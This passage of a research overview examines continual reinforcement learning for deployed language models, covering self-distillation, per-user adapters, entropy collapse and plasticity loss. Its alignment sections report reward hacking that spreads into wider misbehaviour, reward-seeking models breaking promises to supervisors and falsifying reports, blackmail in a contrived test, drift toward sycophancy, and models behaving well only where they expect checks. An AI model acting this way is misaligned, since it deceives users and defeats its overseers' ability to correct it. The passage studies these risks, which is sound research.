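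The comparison with GRPO has a serious flaw, though. Self-distillation used ten times GRPO's learning rate and four times as many questions per update. The learning rate followed the original work on the method, so this is a reasonable test of the published recipe. But Piskorz and colleagues found that a high learning rate can cause forgetting by itself, and these runs don't show how much of the damage would remain at GRPO's rate.

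The results conflict less with those of Shenfeld and colleagues than they seem to, because that study compared self-distillation with SFT, not RL. Wang and colleagues used the first three tasks to train a version of their model that does not reason at length. Its average accuracy started at 51.6% and ended at 71.8% with GRPO, 11.6% with self-distillation and 0% with SFT. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, self-distillation caused slightly less forgetting than GRPO, with average scores on other abilities falling from 43.5% to 42.4%, compared with 41.8% for GRPO, but that model had learned only one task. A deployed model would face many tasks in succession, so the longer test by Wang and colleagues is more relevant.

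### When the teacher misleads the student

The teacher usually treats the feedback as right. If a user complains that a correct figure is too high, the teacher may lower that figure's probability, and the student will then learn the user's error. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method alone cannot distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

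Poor hints can also make training unstable. *OpenClaw-RL* considers several hints and picks the one under which the teacher's most likely tokens overlap most with the student's. It also limits how much any single token can affect the update. These measures should keep the changes small, but the selection step may reject a correct hint that calls for a completely different approach.

The student can also learn to act as if it had seen the hint. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, some students began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when they had no text in front of them. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this. Ronak Malde of Trajectory described a more serious case in a talk that AI Engineer summarised. A hint revealed that the last three digits of a calculation were 000, and the resulting reasoning worked backwards from the answer. A model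 trained this way could not do the same on a new problem, because it would not have the hint.

To address this, Malde has another model remove the answer from the hint. If a user cannot log in because a login token has expired, the raw hint is that the token has expired. The filtered hint is to search the logs, which the model should also do next time. He says the filter works "decently well". He also describes giving the teacher only part of a hint to soften the update.

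The teacher's guidance also becomes less useful after an early mistake. Suppose an agent opens the wrong file at its third step and spends the next 50 editing it. The teacher has information about which file was right, but it is scoring the student's actual steps, so its guidance mostly favors turning back and never shows how to edit the right file. Patel suggests having the teacher rewrite everything after the error, a technique called trajectory-refined distillation. The student would then learn partly from text it didn't write, which loses some of the benefit of on-policy data. Malde instead measures how far the student and teacher disagree at each step and reduces the weight of steps where the student has gone off course. If the attempt recovers, later steps count again.

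### An adapter for each user or firm

If a model can learn from one person, the developer needs somewhere to keep the result. An adapter is the usual proposal. The common kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B · A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have 16 columns and A 16 rows. Together, B and A hold about 131,000 trainable numbers, under 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The adapter is small enough that one large model can serve many users, each with their own. One user's bad feedback cannot make the model worse for anyone else, and deleting the adapter undoes its training.

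Adapters reduce the compute and storage needed for personal models, but they don't provide more experience to learn from. The CLaaS experiment trained an adapter on only 100 scenarios, but it used a reliable automatic verifier.

An adapter for a whole organisation is easier to justify than one for a single user. A firm with 500 workers who each give an agent 20 tasks a week would produce 10,000 tasks weekly, more than Dong and colleagues used in a round of training. The workers would share software, procedures and customers that a general model lacks information about. The adapter's mistakes would also affect all of them. They would disagree about matters of taste, but personal preferences could stay in notes, where a few lines are often enough.

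When the developer moves to a new base model, it loses the adapters unless it retrains each one, just as it loses the gains from live RL.

### Practising in "dreams"

A model could also make up for scarce experience by generating more. Patel describes an idea he calls dreaming, in which a model builds a simulation from what it has seen at work, practises there, and updates its weights. He calls it "much more speculative" than self-distillation.

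Patel's precedent is EfficientZero, a game-playing program. After two hours with an Atari game it had never seen, it would probably beat a person who had also had two hours to learn. But for every step it took in the real game, it took dozens in simulation, using a great deal of computing power to make up for its limited real experience. Patel imagines a command that would apply the same approach to an agent. At the end of a session, it would write practice environments for the skills that a particular user needs, whereas today's tools only write a summary.

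Practising in a simulator would give RL the resets and repeated attempts that real work lacks, but the simulator would have to be accurate despite being built from little experience. A model can learn how a firm's expense system responds to a form from a few examples and the system's documentation, and then practise on a copy a thousand times. A few meetings with a client reveal much less about how that client would react to a different offer. If the simulated client is too easily persuaded, the model will learn to exploit that weakness, and only another real meeting can expose the error.

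Patel expects that by the end of 2027 an agent might work alongside someone for a week and then receive a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the developer would distil the whole session into the weights, perhaps with some dreaming. The rating would supply at most one bit a week, so the model would learn almost entirely from the session itself, and a mistaken thumbs up could train it on a week of bad work.

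## What happens after many rounds of updates?

A single mistaken thumbs up does little harm if later updates correct it. But the model that learned the mistake also produces the next week's work, and most experiments are too short to show whether such errors fade or grow. Kongsilp ran much longer experiments, simulating 127 "lives" of two small Qwen3 models. Most lasted two weeks, and six lasted a year.

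### Thirty tasks a day, training every night

In most of these lives, a model with 600 million parameters shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store. Each day it attempted 30 purchases, and a simulated user responded to each one in words. A judge selected attempts for training, and overnight the system trained an adapter on them with SFT, replaying the 150 most recent training examples. With every judge except the true outcome, the model also got one retry after a rejected attempt. A successful retry became a training example and supplied a preference pair for DPO. On most mornings, the model was tested on 50 held-out tasks and scored from 0 to 100.

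SFT on a fresh accepted attempt moves the weights in the same direction as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for accepted attempts, 0 for rejected ones and no baseline. The method is still not policy-gradient RL, because it also trains on replayed attempts from older versions of the model.

One judge used the true outcome, which a deployed system rarely has. Another was the model itself, which reviewed its own attempt with or without the user's words. A third was a fixed rule that was given the user's exact verdict. Kongsilp also built a separate, frozen model that received only the user's request and reaction. It had an early version, a lenient one that often counted polite thanks as approval, and a strict one that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict.

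The table gives average exam scores from several experiments. Models started at about 13 to 15.

| Judge | Day 14 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 62–63 | 62 on day 60; 61 after a year (one life) |
| User's verdict, read without error | 42 | not run |
| The model itself | 27 | not run |
| The model itself, with the user's words | 23 | 5 after a year (separate lives) |
| Early reader | 40 | not run |
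| Lenient reader | 22.5 | not run |
| Strict reader | 45 | 15 on day 60 |
| No learning | 14 | not run |

The self-judged models improved quickly and then lost most of their gains. Those without access to the user's words averaged 55 on day 7, and all had fallen by day 14. In the year-long lives, the self-judged models peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and never recovered. Kongsilp tried four adapter designs, including one whose learning rate halved every four days, and performance declined with all four. The model that learned from true outcomes held steady all year, so nightly training alone did not cause the decay.

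A simple calculation suggests that the judge got worse. Suppose it accepts 80% of successes and 40% of failures, and each night's training raises the model's success rate to the share of successes among the accepted attempts. The odds of success then double every night, taking the rate from 20% to 33%, 50% and 67%. Even a mediocre judge should therefore keep helping if its accuracy doesn't decline. But here the judge was the model being trained, and the failures it learned from were the ones it had mistaken for successes. Kongsilp did not test this explanation. The retries and preference pairs could also have contributed, since the models that learned from true outcomes had neither.

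### One bad night

The lenient reader failed in a different way. Two of its five lives reached 55 and 57 by day 14. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night, because each had learned from one to three attempts in which the model politely gave up. In one of these, the model bought nothing, and the reader gave the top score to the user's warm thanks for trying. After that, the three models hardly ever completed a purchase, so failures made up 96–100% of everything they learned from.

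Such a night is quite likely. At first the model bought nothing on about 80% of tasks, and the simulated users politely gave up after roughly half of those, or about 12 times a day. The lenient reader misread 15.8% of these reactions, or about two a night. The strict reader misread 1.0%, so about one life in nine would be expected to learn from a give-up on its first night. One of the five lives with the strict reader did, and it also collapsed.

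The strict reader's other four lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the true-outcome models. Their scores then fell to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60, even though failures made up only 2–10% of their lessons.

On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, the success rate of a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days. On this benchmark, 80% of the strict reader's lessons were cases where the agent had failed but the customer, unaware of the failure, had thanked it.

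### How far the finding carries

Across 97 two-week lives on WebShop, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (the Spearman rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse ranking). This is partly circular, because a model that has stopped succeeding has only failures to learn from. Excluding the true-outcome lives, the correlation was −0.61. The first night gives cleaner evidence because every model started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used a reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those had final scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, 12 finished with at least 28, and the one that scored lower never learned anything.

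The models were small, which considerably limits how far these results generalize. Nearly all they learned from WebShop was to complete a purchase. When they were trained on true outcomes, the share of exam tasks that ended in a purchase rose from 19% to 99%, while the average quality of a purchase fell from 67 to 63. Two bad lessons can undo such a fragile habit, but they would be unlikely to stop a large model from completing purchases. A larger model may also judge its own work better.

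The users were also simulated, and Kongsilp designed the ones on WebShop. The strict reader's labelling guide included a near copy of a give-up that the lenient reader had misjudged. Kongsilp did not design the τ²-bench customers, but that experiment had only three lives per condition. The study is good evidence that small errors in choosing lessons can compound, but it is a poor guide to how fast this would happen in a commercial product.

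### When outputs stop varying

Even with accurate rewards, RL tends to make a model's outputs more alike, which can eventually cause the entropy collapse that the K2 team saw in its smallest model. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different options, and it is zero when the model always chooses the same one.

Suppose a model gives a common right answer 70% of the time, a rare right answer 20% and a wrong answer 10%. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.9 and the advantages are +0.1, +0.1 and −0.9. The common answer comes up 3.5 times as often as the rare one, so training raises its logit 3.5 times as fast. With a learning rate of 1, one average update raises the common answer to 71.8% and lowers the wrong one to 8.7%. The rare right answer also falls, to 19.5%, although it earned full reward, so the model will sample it less often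 from then on. Entropy drops from 0.80 to 0.77 nats.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive an approximate rule for one update:

change in entropy ∝ −E[A(a) · L(a) · π(a)]

Here π(a) is the probability of token a, A(a) is its advantage, and L(a) is its log-probability minus the average log-probability. Entropy falls when the model is rewarded for tokens it already favours, and rises when it is rewarded for unlikely ones.

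In experiments with Qwen3-8B, GRPO removed nearly 90% of the model's entropy. The model was first trained on either competition mathematics or AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, and the best checkpoint was then trained on the other task. Models trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while models trained with methods that preserve entropy kept exploring. Entropy collapse can therefore do the most harm after the task changes, which is a problem for a deployed model that has to keep learning.

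Collapse can also come early. *What Broke & Why* (2026) records a search agent whose entropy slid from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps.

Developers can counter this by rewarding variety. A method from Petrenko and colleagues adds a bonus to the advantage of unlikely tokens, doubling the bonus when entropy is below its starting level and halving it when entropy is above. *STARE* (2026) also steers towards a target entropy, and reports thousands of stable RL steps in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. This is the most encouraging evidence on long runs, though it comes from tasks with automatic rewards. In a product, users also receive the exploratory answers, many of which will be worse.

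Software faults may have caused some reported entropy collapses. Petrenko and colleagues found that a common low-precision number format biases the ratio of new to old token probabilities upwards, so clipping stops increases in the probability of good but unlikely tokens too early. When they corrected the rounding and used a more precise format, one method's entropy rose instead of collapsing.

### Reusing old experience

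Stale data speeds up the loss of variety. The GRPO runs, which used each batch of outputs twice, lost considerably more entropy than a strictly on-policy method that used each batch once. Clipping slows this loss but can't stop it. Petrenko and colleagues prove that with the usual clipping limit of 0.2, an update cannot cut the entropy of the next token by more than 20%. Ten updates that each cut it by 20% would still remove 89% of it.

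Staleness may also explain why the strict reader's models faded, although Kongsilp leaves the cause open. Those models gained about two lessons a day, and the replay buffer held 40 to 50, so each lesson stayed in nightly training for about three weeks. With true outcomes, about 20 new lessons a day replaced the old ones within two or three days. The fading models kept retraining on a few attempts by much older versions of themselves. Similar repetition caused heavy forgetting in Chen and colleagues' SFT experiments.

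A scarcity of lessons is a weaker explanation on its own. Several models with the early reader learned from seven or fewer lessons in two weeks and still kept their gains, but nobody followed them for longer. Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day to test whether clean lessons also fade when scarce.

### Losing the ability to learn

A model whose entropy has collapsed can still learn from examples it didn't generate. Loss of plasticity is more serious, because the network learns slowly even when it has the right answers to train on. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to the problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. Standard methods gradually lost plasticity on image recognition and RL tasks until they learned no better than a shallow network.

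Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models. They trained eight models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on a repeating cycle of eight languages, with 5 billion tokens of each language at a time. At the end of each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

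At first, the larger models learned Vietnamese faster after each cycle, presumably because the other languages helped. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The turning point came later in larger models and roughly followed a power law:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins, and P is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent individual tokens. Doubling P makes T about 1.8 times as large. The formula predicts that the decline begins at 1.8 trillion tokens for a one-billion-parameter model and at about 9 trillion for a seven-billion-parameter model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that both figures fit earlier observations of models that became harder to fine-tune after very long pretraining.

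The formula gives about 60 trillion tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters, but a model that size is more than 200 times as large as the largest one tested. The experiments also used pretraining, and a token of RL may reduce plasticity either more or less than a token of pretraining. The measured slowdowns were also small. Entropy collapse looks like the more immediate danger for large deployed models.

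Abrupt changes of language did not fully explain the decline, since three of the models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that some layers had largely stopped responding (in one model, more than 95% of the units in a single layer were nearly inactive), but no internal measurement tracked the decline in every model. They suggest limiting the size of the weights more strongly or resetting inactive units, but did not test either remedy in this setting. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reports that such remedies can keep an agent trainable in simpler environments built for endless learning, but the learning problem remains hard.

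### How a model changes its own training data

Each update changes the experience a model collects next, so Zhang and colleagues warn that errors in feedback can affect later learning. Correct feedback can also skew what a model learns. On τ²-bench, Kongsilp also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on true outcomes, so every lesson was a real success. Because the model succeeded more often with airline customers, 72% of its lessons came from them, even though retail had more than twice as many training tasks. Over 30 days, success rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks, but fell from 11% to 6% on retail tasks and from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which the model never practised. The retail drop is within the noise, but telecom success fell in all six lives trained on true outcomes.

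GRPO should weaken this loop, because a task that the model always completes no longer changes the weights, but it can't help with tasks that users stop bringing. Suppose half of all requests concern coding, where the model succeeds 80% of the time, and half concern tax, where it succeeds 40% of the time. If the people with tax questions leave, the average success rate rises from 60% to 80%, even though the model has learned nothing and gets no more practice at tax. Kongsilp's WebShop users could not behave like this, because their reactions depended on the latest outcome and a randomly drawn personality, not on how often the model had failed them.

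An agent also changes its environment. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes RL on phones, where a full reset takes several minutes and no action on the device can undo a published social media post. Changes left over from earlier tasks can make later ones trivial. For example, an agent told to switch on a setting that is already on earns the reward for doing nothing. The system therefore fully resets the phones from time to time.

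Romain Froger and colleagues studied this kind of carry-over in *No Reset* (2026). According to Voss's *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (2026), they turned two benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks in which the conversation, files and earlier mistakes carried forward. Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable on these sequences. Training them by RL on whole sequences made them more reliable, including on new kinds of task. Voss gives no figures for either result.

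*CRONOS* (2026) reports results for simulated robots that had to perform four tasks in a row. Robots trained with frequent resets did about as well on the first task as those trained with fewer. On the second task, one control model succeeded 40% of the time after training with fewer resets and 26% after training with frequent ones. By the fourth task, training with fewer resets had nearly doubled that model's success rate and tripled another's. Training on single tasks that always start from a clean state therefore seems not to teach robots to work from whatever state the last task left behind. Chen et al. (2026) apply a similar idea to language models, using RL on long sequences in which the model alternates between solving a task and updating its own notes.

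Whether resetting a working environment helps is less clear. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long data-analysis tasks and reset the environment once partway through. The reset helped on tasks where the agent's accuracy was low without it and hurt on tasks where accuracy was high. But the comparison used the same questions to group the tasks and to measure the effect. Chance alone would make the worst group look better on a second run and the best group look worse, so the real effect is probably smaller than it appears.

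### Restart, replay or roll back?

If a model starts to decay, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this for a nine-billion-parameter research agent that makes up to 75 tool calls per task. The system looks for a sustained fall in entropy while the reward has stopped rising, because falling entropy alone may just mean that the model has become rightly confident. It then restores the weights and optimiser state from before the collapse, and resumes training with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate, since the same settings could lead to the same collapse. In the main run, the agent went back to step 20 and continued to improve. However, Tai and colleagues also raised the limit on tool calls for the later test, so the rollback may not account for the whole gain.

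Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint works best when the damage is sudden. A 50-task exam would reveal an overnight fall in score from 15 to 0. But the strict reader's models lost slightly less than a point a day, and the sampling error on 50 pass-or-fail tasks is about seven points. By the time a developer could be sure of the decline, it would have affected all the recent checkpoints.

Restarting from the original release handles slow decay better because it also restores variety and plasticity. But it erases what the model has learned since release, so the developer has to retrain it on stored experience. *Reset & Distill* (2024) used an early form of this approach with simulated robots. A fresh network learned each new task, and the system then trained a second, lasting network to imitate it while retaining earlier tasks. For a language model, the fresh copy would be the release checkpoint,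 since starting from scratch would mean repeating pretraining.

Bad lessons in the store remain after a restart, but restarting gives the developer a chance to relabel them using evidence that arrived late, such as a returned purchase. Without better labels, restarting Kongsilp's self-judged models every week would have prevented the worst scores, but each time the scores would have returned to about 13 and climbed to the same peak.

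Replay is meant to prevent decay, but Kongsilp's loop used it throughout and the model still collapsed. The loop stored the most recent examples regardless of quality, so the collapsed model kept training on its mistakes. Kongsilp suggests balancing the replayed examples across skills, and a developer could also replay only verified successes. Neither approach has been tested at length, and none of these studies compares replay, restarts and rollback on the same run.

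Companies that make large models, including Cursor, replace them fairly often anyway, and each new base model starts without the damage the old one accumulated. Slow decay is a bigger threat to a personal adapter on someone's phone, which might run for years without anyone testing it.

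## Does a model's alignment survive continued training?

A model is aligned to the extent that it acts as its developer and users intend, even when nobody is checking. A daily exam can show that a model has stopped completing purchases, but a decline in honesty is much harder to notice if the model stays just as capable. Developers usually leave some safety training until late, so that little else can undo it before release. Live RL would add unlimited training after that, with rewards that mostly measure something other than alignment.

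### Three ways a model's values could change

Developers usually choose the tasks a model trains on, and can leave out those that reward bad conduct. In live RL, users choose the tasks, and training reinforces whatever succeeds at them. Jobs can change people in a similar way. Billing by the hour may make someone less honest about time, and working in sales may make them better at manipulating people. Some users will also want help with things the developer would never have trained the model to do. In one test of OpenClaw-RL, the agent learned to do a simulated student's homework without obvious signs that AI had done it.

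A model might also revise its own goals. An agent on a long project sometimes has to reassess whether a subgoal is still worth pursuing, and it could reassess its broader instructions in the same way when they conflict or don't fit the situation. It might then replace many specific values with one simpler principle, as a person might move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. This could be an improvement or a disaster. In an ordinary chat, such conclusions disappear when the session ends, but an agent that learns continually could save them and act on them later. Whether agents will do this is disputed. They may reconsider only their methods, or they may reflect on their original values and largely keep them.

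Finally, a trait could spread from one copy of a model to all the others if the copies share weight updates or a memory file. Values that lead a copy to influence the others would have an advantage, because a copy with those values has a reason to write them into the shared memory.

These risks are greater when a model stores what it learns in its weights and nothing limits how far the weights can move. If the lessons are in a text file instead, a developer can read them and delete the bad ones, although an agent can also copy the file more easily. These are arguments about what could happen. Experiments have begun to test how rewards alter a model's traits and how traits pass between models, but the idea that agents will revise their own goals remains largely untested.

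### Traits that grow without a reward

RL can make a behaviour more common even if the reward ignores it. This happens when the behaviour tends to appear in the same outputs as something that does earn reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that is visible in the output, such as flattery, the equation is:

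change in the average trait level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability. The covariance is positive when outputs that show more of the trait gain probability.

Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its replies, and users accept 60% of the flattering replies and 50% of the plain ones. An update multiplies the probability of every accepted reply by 1.048 and of every rejected reply by 0.948, which keeps the total probability at 1. The share of flattering replies then rises from 20% to 20.16%. It rises by the same amount whether users liked the flattery itself or something else that came with it.

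In their main experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Separate runs used suggestions that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. The researchers tested each model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. After only 100 updates, the models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one.

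The likely reason is that the questions had four options, so a random guess was right only a quarter of the time. Copying a suggestion that is right half the time earns more reward than guessing, and more than doing the sum if the model usually gets it wrong. Something similar could happen in deployment. Programmers are usually right about their own code, so agreeing with them will tend to coincide with success. A model could therefore learn to defer to its users even if the developer removed every reward for pleasing them. A much more capable model would gain less from copying on easy questions, but it would also face questions where the user has better information.

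A trait that never appears in the outputs can't spread in this way, so its starting frequency matters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) accepts that most safety-relevant behaviours are already present after SFT, but found that RL can change how common they are dramatically. Starting frequency and the reward advantage of a behaviour together predicted these changes better than starting frequency alone. For each batch, the rule is:

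gain in log-weight = k · p · Ā

The log-weight works like a logit and determines how likely the behaviour is. Here, p is the share of outputs that show the behaviour, Ā is the average advantage of those outputs, and k is a constant that depends on the training recipe.

Rare behaviours therefore grow slowly at first, because few outputs reinforce them. If the model has only two ways to behave and the difference in reward between them stays constant, the rule implies that the one with the higher reward takes about 3.5 times as long to go from 1% to 10% as from 10% to 90%. An ordinary training run might end during the slow part. Live RL has no fixed end, so a bad behaviour that looked rare and stable for months could become common within weeks.

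### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

Reward hacking is a bigger problem if it spreads beyond the task where it started. Composer's broken tool calls, for example, were a nuisance in one product. Models learn such tricks readily. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained in four deliberately flawed environments often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. The flaws included a score the model could tamper with and a task it graded itself.

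In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in RL environments from the company's own production training also misbehaved in other ways. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. When a shortcut earns reward, the model learns that getting the grader's approval is different from doing the task properly, and training pushes it towards the approval.

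MacDiarmid and colleagues tested inoculation prompting as one remedy. The training instructions tell the model that the shortcut is acceptable, so taking it no longer goes against the developer's request and gives the model less practice at disobeying. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still lead to bad generalisation.

Inoculation would be awkward in a live product. Including the instruction in real sessions would encourage the model to cheat real users. The developer could instead add it later, when training on the saved session, but the model would then learn from outputs it produced under different instructions, so the data would no longer be strictly on-policy. Removing the exploit quickly seems safer, and the risk of wider effects is a reason to do so even when the exploit does little harm.

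### Whose approval does the model pursue?

A model that does what its developer intends behaves the same as one that does whatever earns reward, as long as the reward is accurate. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes will earn reward from its grader, the process that scores its outputs.

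The method changes those beliefs and measures what happens:

1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, which imply that the grader prefers one thing and users or developers prefer the opposite.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on them, so that it treats the claims as true.
3. Fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each follows the grader's supposed preference.

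Stating the preferences in the prompt would be easier, but a capable model may recognise the test. GPT-5.5 recognised it and submitted code in the style that users preferred. The documents also have to say that users and the grader prefer different styles. Otherwise, a model that learned only that the grader likes a certain style might adopt it because it assumed that users liked it too.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from one RL run that trained a version of OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. They tested whether the model followed the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law on trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader over each of the other three. Its choices between users, leadership and the law changed much less, so it was not simply becoming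 more responsive to authority in general.

They then tested the model on a more important choice. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
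| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader. The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty earned reward, and much less honest when it did not. A test in which the model could falsify a regulatory report gave a similar result.

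Training a model to cheat had the same effect. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack its rewards shifted its coding style towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

There are three reasons to be cautious about these results. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the numbers don't describe the model OpenAI released. The rise was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. The method also made one mistake when the team tried it on models they had trained to please a known party. On three of the four tests, it rated the model trained to please users as leaning slightly towards the grader.

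*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that RL does not always make a model seek reward. Other companies' models do show signs of the behaviour, though. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

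Training against bad behaviour during live RL may not remove a model's tendency to seek reward. If a reward-seeking model lies and the developer penalises the lie, the model may learn only that this grader checks for this kind of lie. It could then behave well wherever it predicts a check and badly elsewhere, and the developer could not detect the problem from its reward.

### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

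*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this might happen. In each attempt at a task, the model being trained either uses a skill specific to that kind of task or first reasons about what the grader will reward. Both approaches improve with practice, and whichever earns more reward becomes more common.

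Suppose there is enough computing power for 1,000 attempts. With ten kinds of task, each specific skill gets up to 100 attempts' worth of practice, but with 1,000 kinds it gets only one. Reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards, applies to every task, so it can get all 1,000 in either case. More variety therefore weakens the specific skills but not reward-seeking. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

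That conclusion holds only if reasoning about the grader gives better results on average than not doing so, and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. The toy model also assumes that practice at a specific skill doesn't help an agent that reasons about the grader, which its author calls unrealistic. Variety in training tasks would also favour other habits that are useful across tasks, such as careful reading and arithmetic. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could select for, and not an especially favoured one.

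Neither work is about deployed products, but the argument plausibly extends to them. Real users' requests are more varied than any set of training environments, and few repeat exactly, so if the prediction is right, live RL should strengthen general strategies more than narrow tricks. Which general strategy it strengthens most would depend on the reward. Reward-seeking succeeds only if the model can predict what earns reward, and a stranger's reaction is harder to predict than a coding test. Live use might instead favour a habit of working out what each user wants to hear. That could make a model more attentive, or it could produce the kind of flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.

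### How traits pass between models

Agents that share notes or transcripts could copy a cheat from one another without any training, and live RL could then make the cheating persist. If a cheat succeeds and goes unnoticed, the agents that copied it will also earn reward, and the next update will make every instance of the model more likely to cheat from the start.

Traits can also pass through training data in ways that are hard to block. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini trained only with SFT, which was sometimes confused about the date and would blackmail in a contrived test. Most of this behavior came from the teacher model that wrote the training examples. For some small sets of prompts, having another model write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. The trait was evidently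 present in more of the teacher's answers than anyone could identify.

One proposed explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model acquires traits from unrelated text, provided the text comes from a model with the same starting weights. Copies of a deployed model meet that condition. A developer that trains each version on the previous version's successful sessions could therefore pass on a bad trait even after removing every session that visibly shows it. This risk applies to live RL, where filtering is an obvious safeguard, and to companies that train new models on old models' sessions.

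### Can continued training protect good behaviour?

The same training loop that changes a model's values could also repair them. A developer that discovers a fault in a frozen model can change its instructions, return to an earlier version or wait for the next release. With live RL, the developer could train against the fault the same day. It would still have to notice the fault first, and it couldn't rely on complaints to reveal lies that users believe.

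A more ambitious approach is character training, which rewards general traits such as honesty instead of success at particular tasks, in the hope that a model with firm values will keep them when later rewards conflict with them. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used RL to train models on realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education, rewarding traits that included truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The training produced broad improvements on several alignment-related benchmarks.

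OpenAI did not publish its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own and tried to reproduce the result. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, 100 steps of GRPO improved the traits in fields the training had not covered. The model also did better on other alignment tests and was harder to corrupt with prompts that assigned it a harmful persona. The effect was much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect their data was not good enough to improve those models and that newer models have less room for improvement.

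Those 100 steps used about 51,000 attempts, far fewer than the 400 million requests that Cursor's Tab handles in a day. A developer could therefore add a short period of character training before every live release. Training for good behaviour would then come last again, as it used to.

Alternating between character training and training on live rewards may have side effects. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that the outcome depends partly on whether a model can tell the training environments apart. If it can, it may learn a conditional policy, which behaves differently in each. Character training would then teach the model to be honest only in scenarios that look like character training, while live rewards continued to shape its behaviour on real tasks. Using real requests for both kinds of training would make them harder to tell apart.

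None of these studies followed a deployed model through live RL. The o3 checkpoints came from a training run before release. The experiments with arithmetic hints and beneficial traits each lasted 100 updates, which would take three weeks at Cursor's pace of one update every five hours. A direct test would give a model character training, expose it to months of rewards from real users, and repeat the broken-promise experiment at intervals. It would compare the results with those of an otherwise identical model that had no character training.

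## How can a model that keeps changing be tested and overseen?

Repeating an alignment test at intervals is harder once the model is a product, because each test covers only one checkpoint. A developer that updates every five hours, as Cursor did with Composer, can release up to about 1,750 versions a year. A two-week evaluation would span about 67 of them, and users would have moved to a newer version before it finished.

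Small risks also add up at this pace. If each update had a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a serious fault that the developer's tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault within a year would be about 83%.

### How test results go out of date

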